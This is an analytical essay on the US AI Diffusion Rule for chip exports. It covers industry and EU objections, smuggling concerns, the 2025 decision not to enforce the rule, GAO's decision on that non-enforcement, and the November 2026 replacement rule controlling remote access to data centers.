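Smith mainly argued that customers in middle destinations who doubted that American chips would keep arriving would look for another supplier, most obviously China. On this view even a generous limit could do harm, because a company planning a data center that will run for ten years cares about supply after 2027 as well as this year's order. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represent chip and technology companies, also warned that the United States would cede markets to its competitors.

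Heim replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that China had few chips to offer. Export controls on chipmaking equipment limited its production, and its own AI companies wanted the chips it could make. Middle-tier countries could also get computing power from American cloud companies with UVEU status.

Evidence from 2025 favors Heim, at least for the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under the Trump administration, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Even if each chip had matched an H100, the year's output would have been smaller than the 2027 limit for one NVEU in one country. But the 2025 estimate is weak evidence of what Huawei could have exported by 2027, the period Smith's customers were worried about.

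The Trump administration acted directly against Huawei exports. On the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes the guidance as a warning that even storing or servicing the chips was presumptively illegal, because Huawei had probably built them with American technology without permission. A buyer in a middle destination therefore faced legal risk if it chose Huawei, with or without the Diffusion Rule.

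### The country list

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were allied destinations, and the other 17 were middle destinations. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but a company moving H100s from Germany to Poland would have needed an American license or an exception. On January 13, 2025, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states. They argued that selling to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

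Without a published assessment, Poland could not see where it had fallen short, and it had no path to allied status. Anthropic supported sorting destinations into three groups, but proposed that those in the middle group with secure data centers should be able to obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

By May 2025 BIS had adopted the diplomatic objection. According to Kharon, BIS complained in its announcement that the rule had given countries "second-tier status".

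The November 2026 replacement rule supports part of each side's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in it as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All five had been middle destinations, so the earlier concern about diversion through that group had some basis. But BIS did not list Poland or Switzerland, which makes it harder to defend the Diffusion Rule's decision to give them the same default limit as Malaysia.

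Individual deals continued too. From July 10, 2026, government agencies of the United Arab Emirates, including the defense ministry, could receive advanced chips without a license, according to a provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that tracks trade regulations. The approval did not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.

### An advantage for the largest cloud companies

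Under the UVEU shares, the largest companies could install the most chips abroad. They could also spread the cost of security measures and audits over more data centers. Smith said in January 2025 that Microsoft was confident it could meet the security standards and still serve its customers around the world, which few small cloud companies could have said.

The defense is convincing on quantity, because smaller companies could place more chips in one country by choosing NVEU status. It is less convincing on cost, because both kinds of validated end user had to meet the same security baseline. Oracle was also one of the rule's fiercest critics, even though it is a large cloud provider.

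In November 2026 BIS removed the advantage for size but kept one for nationality. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive advanced chips in the five listed countries without a license if the required reports are filed. A small American cloud provider therefore gets the same treatment as Microsoft, while a Malaysian provider building in Malaysia needs a license. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives December 1, 2026, as the start of the first monthly reporting cycle.

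### Ordinary commercial computing

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, said in a statement on January 13, 2025 that the rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs and consumer hardware. This was misleading about what buyers would face, because sellers could ship gaming chips almost anywhere without a license.

Oracle made a better version of the argument when it said that companies use data-center chips for a great deal of routine commercial work. An online retailer may need thousands of them to recommend products. TPP measures what a chip can do, so 10,000 H100s counted the same against a limit whether they recommended products or trained a frontier model. BIS could reply that the owner might switch from one use to the other without buying anything new.

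In 2026 BIS partly accepted Oracle's point. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, from its new control on data centers that serve customers from embargoed destinations. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which is harder to check than the number of chips.

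Anthropic argued that the rule was too loose on small orders because smugglers could exploit the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception by spreading purchases across several companies. It also asked for more enforcement funding. As evidence of smuggling, it cited cases in which people had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Both companies had a commercial interest in the rule because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with other developers for them.

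In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block listed removing low-volume exceptions among the options for a replacement, along with controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. BIS eventually did both. A Brazilian university could have bought 100 H100s without a license under LPP. The November 2026 replacement requires a license for that order unless another exception covers it, so it is stricter than the original rule for some small buyers.

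### No comment period beforehand

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition without meaningful input from industry. Finkle complained of secrecy. BIS could legally issue the rule without taking comments first. It accepted them for 120 days afterwards, which gave companies a real opportunity to seek changes, but by then it had already chosen the country groups and limits.

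The complaint about procedure applies at least as strongly to the Trump administration's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the comment period closed, that it would not enforce the original rule. The replacement was also an interim final rule, and most of it took effect on the day of publication, with comments due afterwards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the comment deadline as January 19, 2027.

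### An announcement that left the text in place

The May 2025 announcement was a press release with two versions. The Commerce Department said it had "announced" a rescission on the web page, dated May 13, but "initiated" one in the PDF, dated May 12. "Initiated" was closer to the legal position, because BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule but had not amended the regulations. It promised a formal rescission and a replacement later.

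In the government's Spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a "more streamlined framework". On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

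By then Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement, a press release, could count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

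GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decision B-337935 of May 12, finds that the announced plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule was not ready for review because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete the rescission. The rule therefore remained legally in effect. But GAO also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce it was final and applied to everyone, so that decision was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

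Commerce made two main arguments against this. It argued that the announcement only began a longer process and so failed the test that a federal appeals court uses for final agency action. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can exercise oversight. Commerce also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

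GAO had accepted similar arguments before. When the Education Department paused penalties for missed student loan payments, borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so GAO found that their obligations had not changed. GAO considered the Diffusion Rule different because Commerce was acting as if the obligations no longer existed. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal decision would be unlikely to have.

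The decision did not bring the rule back into use, because GAO can advise Congress but cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The text of the regulations still required a license to ship H100s to Warsaw, so a seller shipping without one was relying on BIS's promise.

Companies were also unsure what the promise covered. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that in the Diffusion Rule, BIS had moved its 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in embargoed destinations to a different section of the regulations. Companies asked whether that requirement had lapsed along with the rest of the rule.

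On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS answered that the older requirement still applied, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

### What BIS removed in November 2026

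BIS published the replacement on November 19, 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The old text had remained in the regulations until then. In July, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still listed the data-center guidelines.

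In the summary of the new rule, BIS said that it was formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule, but it did not mention UVEU, NVEU or LPP by name. According to Gayed, BIS removed LPP, the AIA exception, the list of allied destinations and the controls on model weights under 4E091. It also removed the data-center part of the validated end user program from § 748.15, which ended both UVEU and NVEU status.

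Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed "most of" the Diffusion Rule but kept the ACM exception for companies that make products containing advanced chips. BIS also kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

It is less clear whether the rescission also ended the October 2024 data-center program. Rescinding the January 2025 changes could have restored that program. Gayed's description of the deletion suggests that BIS removed it as well, but he does not address it separately.

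It is also unclear whether any company ever held UVEU or NVEU status. According to a September 2025 notice (BIS, 2025), BIS names validated end users in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, so an approved company should have appeared there. GAO discussed the effects of non-enforcement at length and mentioned no holder, but it was not looking for one. Companies could have applied from January 2025, but they had less reason to after May because BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide license requirement that made the status valuable.

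LPP was at least ready for use, since a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, gave exporters a code for LPP shipments. The exception could have helped immediately in middle destinations where BIS required a license before 2025. Whether anyone used it is unknown, and a seller using it after May 2025 would have been taking a risk. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy had in effect set aside the rule's exceptions along with its requirements.

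### From limits on buyers to controls on customers

The new rule does not set country allocations or limit the share of its computing power a company can have abroad. BIS requires licenses for the five listed countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored the license requirements that applied to other countries of concern before 2025. The Polish cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s for Warsaw can now buy them without a license if it is not owned by a company from an embargoed destination and does not plan to rent too many to such a company.

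That last condition is the main new control. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS said that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country. Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in embargoed destinations, or to their subsidiaries.

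That threshold is about 758 H100s, less than half of LPP's yearly limit. The two limits addressed different risks, since LPP excluded buyers from embargoed destinations. A company cannot avoid the new threshold by splitting the chips among sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that are linked to work as a unit.

The control can also apply after delivery. If the Warsaw company began by serving Polish banks and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, it would need a license for the change. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, until February 17, 2027 by Gayed's calculation.
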